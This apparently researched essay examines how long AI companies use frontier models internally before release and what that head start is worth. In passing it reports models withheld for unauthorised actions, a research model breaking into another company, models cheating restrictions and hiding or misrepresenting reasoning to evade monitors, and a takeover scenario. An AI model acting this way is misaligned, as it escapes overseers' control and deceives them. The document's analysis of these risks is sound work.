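Each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates on its own if the product of the three elasticities is above 1, because each improvement then leads to a larger one. Below 1, each improvement is smaller than the last and the effect dies out.

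They estimate that the product exceeds 1 if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of their own productivity gains, they put the actual increase per point at about 9% since coding agents arrived, and note that it has been rising. Two of them write for METR (2026) that this calibration is very loose and meant as a first draft. They consider the second link the most uncertain and don't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

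The 9% may be too high because it depends on self-reported uplift. The rise from 1.3x to 2x in METR's survey comes to only about 3% per point when spread over the index's 14 points a year. But the survey covered many people outside AI companies, who may benefit less.

These percentages give a rough estimate of what early access is worth over several generations of models. At 9%, each gain leads to another about 0.6 times as large, because 9 is 60% of 15. Three weeks of extra progress would bring a further 1.8 weeks, then 1.1 weeks and so on, for a total of about seven and a half weeks. At 3%, the total would be less than four weeks. At 15% or more, the gains would never shrink. This assumes the company keeps its improvements to itself. Once it releases the better model, competitors can use it too, so the model stops adding to the company's lead.

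*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the same threshold as a number similar to an epidemic's reproduction number. According to the paper, AI development can pass the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can also be rapid below it. The straight line on Epoch AI's index is therefore only limited reassurance that the threshold has not been passed. Similarly, one surprisingly good model, such as Mythos Preview, does not establish that the gains compound.

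Even a large speedup could be temporary. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples and takes the easy ones first. If the comparison holds, staff with a new model should gain most in the first weeks, when it finds the improvements that earlier models missed. Doubling the length of early access would then give less than twice the head start.

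Some improvements also have a limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level programs that use a chip at 50% efficiency, which can get at most twice as fast. AI is likely to help most with work of this kind, where a computer can easily check the result. Progress could then speed up for a while and slow again once the remaining problems need better judgement, more data or larger experiments.

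Keeping a model in-house can also slow research by delaying revenue. When a company sells a better model, the revenue pays for more chips, which make the next model better. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that this is already happening at individual AI companies. Suppose that waiting 15 weeks to sell a model delays a 10% increase in the company's chips by 15 weeks. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 for computing, research in that period would go about 4% slower than it would have with the extra chips. That would cancel most of the head start at the low end of the range, but only a small part of it at the high end.

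## How long the gaps have been and whether they will widen

Calculating how long a company's staff had a model to themselves requires the date they first used it and the date customers could buy it. Few models have both dates on record. A blank cell in the table means the date or reason is not in the main public accounts of the model.

| Model | End of training | First staff use | Announcement | Restricted release | General release | Reason for the wait |
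|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude | Spring or summer 2022 | | | | March 2023 | Fear of starting a race |
| GPT-4 | About August 2022 (pretraining) | About September 2022, by one count | 14 March 2023 | | 14 March 2023 | Safety work and revision |
| o1 | | | 12 September 2024 | | 12 September 2024 (preview) | Probably ordinary development |
| o3 | | | 20 December 2024 | | 16 April 2025 (a different version) | Probably cost and product work |
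| Claude 3.5 Opus | | | 2024 | | Never | Disputed |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | By July 2025 | | 5 April 2025 | | Never | Poor performance |
| OpenAI's Olympiad model | | | July 2025 | | Unclear | |
| Muse Spark | By end of December 2025 (pretraining) | | 8 April 2026 | | 8 April 2026 | Behind rivals in tests |
| Claude Mythos Preview | | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Never | Hacking skill, perhaps cost |
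| Claude Fable 5 | | By 3 May 2026 | 9 June 2026 | | 9 June 2026 | |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | | By about 11 May 2026 | May 2026 | | Not by 20 July 2026 | Unauthorised actions |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | | | By June 2026 | | Reportedly shelved | Weak at coding |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | | | 9 July 2026 | Partly US government restrictions |
| GPT-6 Astra | | Probably August 2026 | 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Within about a week | Safety and security work |
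| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model | | By early September 2026, for mathematics | 8 September 2026 | | Not by 24 November 2026 | |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | | | | | Cancelled | Exceeded its instructions |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | | | 17 November 2026 | | 17 November 2026 | |
| Claude behind the Riemann proof | | By early October 2026, for mathematics | 20 November 2026 | | Not by 24 November 2026 | |

Mythos Preview is the only model with an exact date for its first broad internal use. Its 105-day gap runs from that date to the release of Fable 5 rather than to its own release. Fable 5's gap was at least 37 days, which outsiders know only because Jarred Sumner wrote about his port of Bun.

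The other usable figures are estimates. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for about six months before its release began, and probably had GPT-6 Astra for two to four weeks. GPT-6 Astra went first to organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra without this first stage, putting it into ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API on the same day, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

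Averaging these figures or reading a trend into them would be a mistake. Most of the models in the table are well known because a company withheld, delayed or cancelled them, or because they solved a famous problem. A model that went on sale two weeks after staff got it would have made no news, so the table overstates the usual wait. The table also can't include models that outsiders have never heard of, which makes the usual wait look shorter. The research model in the Hugging Face attack would probably have stayed unknown if it had not broken into another company.

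The reasons for the waits are more informative than their lengths. Companies held back some models because they were disappointing, others because they were expensive to run, and several in 2026 because they raised safety concerns. No company in the table has said that it held a model back to deny rivals a research tool, although a company with that motive probably wouldn't say so.

### Ordinary releases

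Outside testing gives a rough minimum for the gap for less famous models, because the company must have had a version of the model by the time an outside group did. The blogger miclchen collected such dates from companies' and testers' reports for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checking its results.

| Model | Outside testers had a version by | Release | Minimum gap |
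|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Early March 2024 | 13 May 2024 | About 10 weeks |
| o1-preview | 3 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 9 days |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 days |

Four of the six minimum gaps are under two weeks. The true gaps were presumably longer, because companies test a model themselves before they invite outside testers. Anthropic, for example, gave staff successive snapshots of Opus 4.6 during late training. But the testers' version may have been worse than the one customers got, and a company can send a model to testers before most of its own staff have it. The dates show when a version existed, but not how many employees were working with it.

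The pace of releases makes very long gaps unlikely for ordinary models. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 70 days later, and Opus 4.8 another 42 days after that. If staff had used Opus 4.8 for four months before its release, they would have had it before customers got Opus 4.6, and Anthropic would have released both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 while its staff already had a better model. That is possible, but a typical gap of a few weeks to two months fits the dates better.

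### Months converted into capability

A month of early access was worth less in 2022 than it is now, because models were improving more slowly. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The expected progress during a gap is its length multiplied by the rate of improvement at the time.

| Period | Length | Points a year | Expected progress |
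|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, end of pretraining to release | 7 months | 8 | 4.7 points |
| GPT-4, estimated staff availability | 6 months | 8 | 4.0 points |
| Mythos Preview, staff use to announcement | 42 days | 15 | 1.7 points |
| Mythos Preview, staff use to general release of Fable 5 | 105 days | 15 | 4.3 points |
| Fable 5, known staff use to release | At least 37 days | 15 | At least 1.5 points |
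| GPT-6 Astra, estimated staff use to start of release | 2 to 4 weeks | 15 | 0.6 to 1.2 points |

Expected progress over the 105-day gap in 2026 was about the same as over GPT-4's seven-month gap, although the 2026 gap was only half as long. By comparison, GPT-5 was 2.6 points ahead of the best model from another company when it came out. Epoch AI's more recent estimate of 14 points a year would lower the expected progress over the 105 days only slightly, from 4.3 points to 4.0.

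If progress speeds up again, the capability gap will grow even if the delay before release stays the same. At 30 points a year, for instance, a 105-day delay would mean a gap of 8.6 points.

These conversions assume that models improve smoothly, but a single model can land well above or below the trend. For 51 days in early 2026, Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview while the best Claude on sale was Opus 4.6. At the usual pace, models improve by about two points in 51 days. On Anthropic's own version of the index, which had been rising at almost the same rate, the two models were about eight points apart, so the conversion would have understated the gap by a factor of four. It would have overstated the gap for Behemoth, which Meta kept in-house for months but which was probably no better than what outsiders could buy.

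### The case for short gaps

A well-connected AI safety researcher tried to estimate for Redwood Research how much an outsider misses. To the researcher, a job at a frontier company, with all the private information that comes with it, seemed as useful for making AI safe as learning everything, including rumours, about 2.5 months earlier than they otherwise would. Company staff whom the researcher asked gave a similar median answer.

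The estimate covers only information and leaves out the benefit of using a new model for research, so it can't replace a figure for the release gap. It is still relevant, because if employees routinely had models that were half a year ahead, they would know what those models could do, and their information advantage should be larger than 2.5 months. But the researcher already hears a good deal from friends at the companies, so employees' advantage over an ordinary outsider is presumably larger than the estimate.

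Outsiders can also learn about a model well before they can use it. Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff got the model, so outsiders could study its abilities from then on. A model of that class went on general sale nine weeks later.

Competition is the main reason to expect short gaps. Redwood Research argues that OpenAI could keep GPT-4 unreleased for seven months because it was far ahead, and that it probably can't delay a leading model that long any more. A company that waits loses customers to whichever rival releases an equally good model first.

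Events in late 2026 partly support this. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra but put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale seven weeks after the press reported the cancellation. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 a week earlier. Both companies kept selling new models despite having reasons to be cautious.

### Why the gaps may widen

The same competition could stop limiting the gap if one company gets far enough ahead. Redwood Research expects employees' information advantage to shrink in the near term and then possibly grow much larger. A company whose AI systems speed up its research might become confident of its lead and face less pressure to release its best models. The systems it sells could then fall further behind those it uses for research.

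So far, the condition for this reversal hasn't been met in public. Through early July 2026, the median lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index lasted only about seven weeks. Companies' unreleased models could be further apart than their public ones, but OpenAI and Anthropic both produced major mathematical results in the autumn, which doesn't suggest that either was far ahead.

AI Frontiers bases its forecast on companies' motive to keep useful tools from competitors. As a model gets better at engineering and research, selling it helps rivals more, so the best systems may become harder for outsiders to see. The article's example is Gemini for Google, an internal coding assistant that Google trained on its own proprietary data. It has no release gap because Google never meant to sell it. Stix and colleagues' self-reinforcing loop supports the same forecast, since a company in such a loop would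 gain more from each month of exclusive use.

Anthropic has found a way to sell a model without giving up all of this advantage. Most customers got Fable 5 on 9 June, but AI developers did not, because its use for building frontier language models is restricted. If other companies do the same, the usual release gap could stay short and hide a long or permanent gap for AI research. Companies would also have less reason to withhold whole models, because they could sell a model and still reserve its use in AI research for themselves.

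The forecast in *Model access for third-parties* is more specific. It puts the likely lag between public models and the best internal ones at three to six months. At 15 index points a year, that would be 3.8 to 7.5 points. The essay lists five things that could keep outsiders behind, in order of expected severity:

1. The company never releases its best model, or gives it only to partners such as the military.
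2. It releases the model late.
3. Safeguards make the public version less useful.
4. High prices or usage limits keep outsiders from running it on the same scale.
5. Outsiders can't train the model further for their own tasks.

According to the essay, lags are likely to grow, mainly because governments will take part in release decisions and tend to move slowly. Stronger models will also need more testing and safeguards. The US government's restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026 are some evidence for this prediction. However, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, so at least that restriction was short.

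The essay considered it plausible, at roughly 10%, that the models of mid-2026 would be the last generation that almost anyone could buy. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the mid-2026 models were not the last. The essay also considers it more likely than not that companies will withhold superhuman AI researchers until they have built something more capable, though no public evidence can settle this yet.

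A commenter objected that AI companies could hardly keep their revenue growing exponentially without selling better models. The author replied that more businesses could adopt existing models, that investors could see the secret models in private demonstrations, and that a government might provide the money. Another commenter suggested that companies could continue making their current products better and cheaper, partly by distillation, while keeping the largest model for themselves. This would be hard to detect from outside, because customers would get regular improvements even if the gap between those products and the best internal model were growing.

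*Beware delaying public deployment* summarises the *AI 2027* scenario, in which a system called Agent-4 fully automates AI research inside the leading company in late 2027 and builds a successor, Agent-5, that doesn't share human goals. By December, Agent-5 is superintelligent, and the leaders of the company and the government defer to it. There is no effective response, partly because public models lag months behind the company's internal ones and few people outside the company and the upper levels of government see what is happening.

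Anthropic's customers waited more than three months for a model of the Mythos class, so the lag of some months in this scenario has a precedent. The scenario is unusual because it requires research to become so fast that a few months separate an ordinary product from a system that could take over. The release gaps recorded so far are not evidence that research will become that fast.

### The debate of November 2026

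In November 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to stop releasing new frontier models to the public. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to sell. Some staff wanted to keep future models for internal use, while others thought the companies should stop training new ones altogether.

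The people who spoke to Mills were worried about two problems with controlling models. The first is that in reinforcement learning, a more capable model gets better at earning its reward by cheating, for example by getting round a safety restriction. The second is that researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced internal models, according to these people, sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the monitors.

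The second problem also affects released models. In a review of GPT-6.2 Astra's system card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI released it anyway. Internal models may be even better at evading monitoring, but the difference is one of degree.

An Anthropic spokesperson rejected the idea that keeping a model in-house makes it safe. "Our responsibility starts in training and covers how we use models ourselves," the spokesperson told Mills, and said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Neither company said it would stop releasing frontier models.

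Anthropic's answer fits the Hugging Face and GitHub incidents, which both involved unreleased models. Keeping models internal would protect the public from misuse by customers, but employees would still work with the same hard-to-control systems, possibly for longer.

The report relies on anonymous sources, and "many employees" could mean a small share of either company. Some employees said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. That fear makes most sense if the commercial pressure to release models is still strong, so it gives some indirect support to the case for short gaps.

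One proposed compromise is for the companies to keep their most capable models to themselves and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. BusinessToday's *'Stop training new models'* adds that researchers consider internal testing and use risky as well. Such products might be nearly as good as the model itself for a mathematician who only wants a proof, but they would be much worse for a rival laboratory or an independent safety researcher, who could not use the model on questions of their own choosing. Redwood Research had already expected companies to move towards finished applications, partly because they are more profitable, and warned that these reveal less about the underlying model.

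A release gap would then have no end date, but OpenAI and Anthropic could not decide alone how far the public falls behind. If Google or a developer of open-weight models kept releasing new models, the public would be only as far behind as those models were behind the best secret one.

### The cost of delaying release

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that safety measures aimed at release can make matters worse. A company that automates its research uses its current model to build the next one. If the current model has bad aims, it can pass them on to its successor. A test just before the successor's release would come too late, and the successor might be able to fake good behaviour during the test, manipulate the release decision, or escape.

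Delaying a public release also has downsides. The public and governments have less time to understand what AI can do and to react, power concentrates in the few organisations with access, and outside safety researchers have to use and study weaker models. According to a footnote in the essay, giving access to a limited set of partners, such as those who got Mythos Preview, misses most of the benefits of a full release.

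The essay recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. For models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, it suggests that companies release them to the public before using them for their own research. The release gap would then be negative, and early access would give no head start.

Besides helping rivals, that policy would give up a benefit of internal use. A company learns about a new model's faults partly by using it in-house, where it can watch the model closely and withdraw access at once. The essay favors trying the model first in settings where the stakes are lower than in AI research.

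The strongest reason to delay a release is to reduce misuse. AI Frontiers suggests that security firms could use the new model in the months before its release to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get it. Anthropic did nearly this with Mythos Preview. *Beware delaying public deployment* agrees that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but considers the risk of catastrophe from models at the Mythos level quite low. It also warns that the public would be less prepared for a sudden jump than for the same progress in small steps.

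The choice between the two positions depends partly on which danger comes first. A few months of defensive use are valuable if the nearest threat is criminals using a public model. But if it is a company whose own systems have taken over its research, those months mainly keep outsiders from seeing what is happening. Slowing internal use together with release, as OpenAI did for part of the summer of 2026, reduces both dangers but also slows research.

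### What outsiders will be able to see

New rules in California, New York and the European Union will produce more information about unreleased models, but apparently not the date staff first used them.

| Rule | What it covers | What it could reveal about internal use | Who learns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
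| California's SB 53 | The same models, before public release | A transparency report with risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | The public |
| New York's RAISE Act, from the start of 2027 | Similar to California's duties before release | A similar report before public release | The public |
| EU code of practice | Models with systemic risk, by default those above 10²⁵ operations | How the company has used the model, including to develop others | Not necessarily the public |

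California's quarterly summaries come closest to providing the missing information. But SB 53, like the EU's code, does not specify the details, and even a complete quarterly summary would show only roughly when staff first used a model. If a company announces a model 42 days after staff get it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, there is about an even chance that both events fall between the same two summaries, in which case the first summary to cover the model would reach the state after the public announcement.

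The transparency reports have a different weakness, because they are due only when a company releases a model to the public. A company doesn't have to report on a model it never releases, and otherwise the report arrives as the head start is ending.

Some rules that help reveal the gap may also lengthen it. The EU's code describes at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations of a model, according to miclchen. A company that gives outside evaluators that long before release has to hold a nearly finished model for about four weeks, and its staff could use the model throughout. Of the six ordinary releases in the table above, only GPT-4o and GPT-5 had outside testers for that long. Four weeks is short compared with the gap for Mythos Preview, but it would be an increase for most models. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns of this sort of side effect.

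Companies could voluntarily add one line to each system card saying when internal use began. Anthropic did so for Mythos Preview. OpenAI described the stages of internal use in Astra's card without dating them, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again has a section on internal deployment. System cards are public, so a date in them would help outsiders more than a confidential report to a state office.

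OpenAI has instead begun to publish some information about the capability gap. On 22 November, its chief scientist published perplexity figures for the company's pretrained models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed perplexity as a basis for shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

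The perplexity figures OpenAI shared include a model that customers don't have. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets them as showing a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. The figures are unusually direct evidence that a company's best base model is ahead of its products. They cover only pretraining, so they don't establish that staff could already use the new model for their work.

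Comparing companies this way will be difficult because developers divide text into tokens differently and test on different material, both of which change the score. OpenAI changed its own tokenization method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published curve may not correct for that. The researcher Toby Ord has also suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

The larger problem is that perplexity leaves out the effects of post-training. By this measure, GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4, which is almost three years older, even though OpenAI had developed its reasoning models in between. If OpenAI had published perplexity figures while o1 was still secret, outsiders would probably have learned little from them about what the company had.
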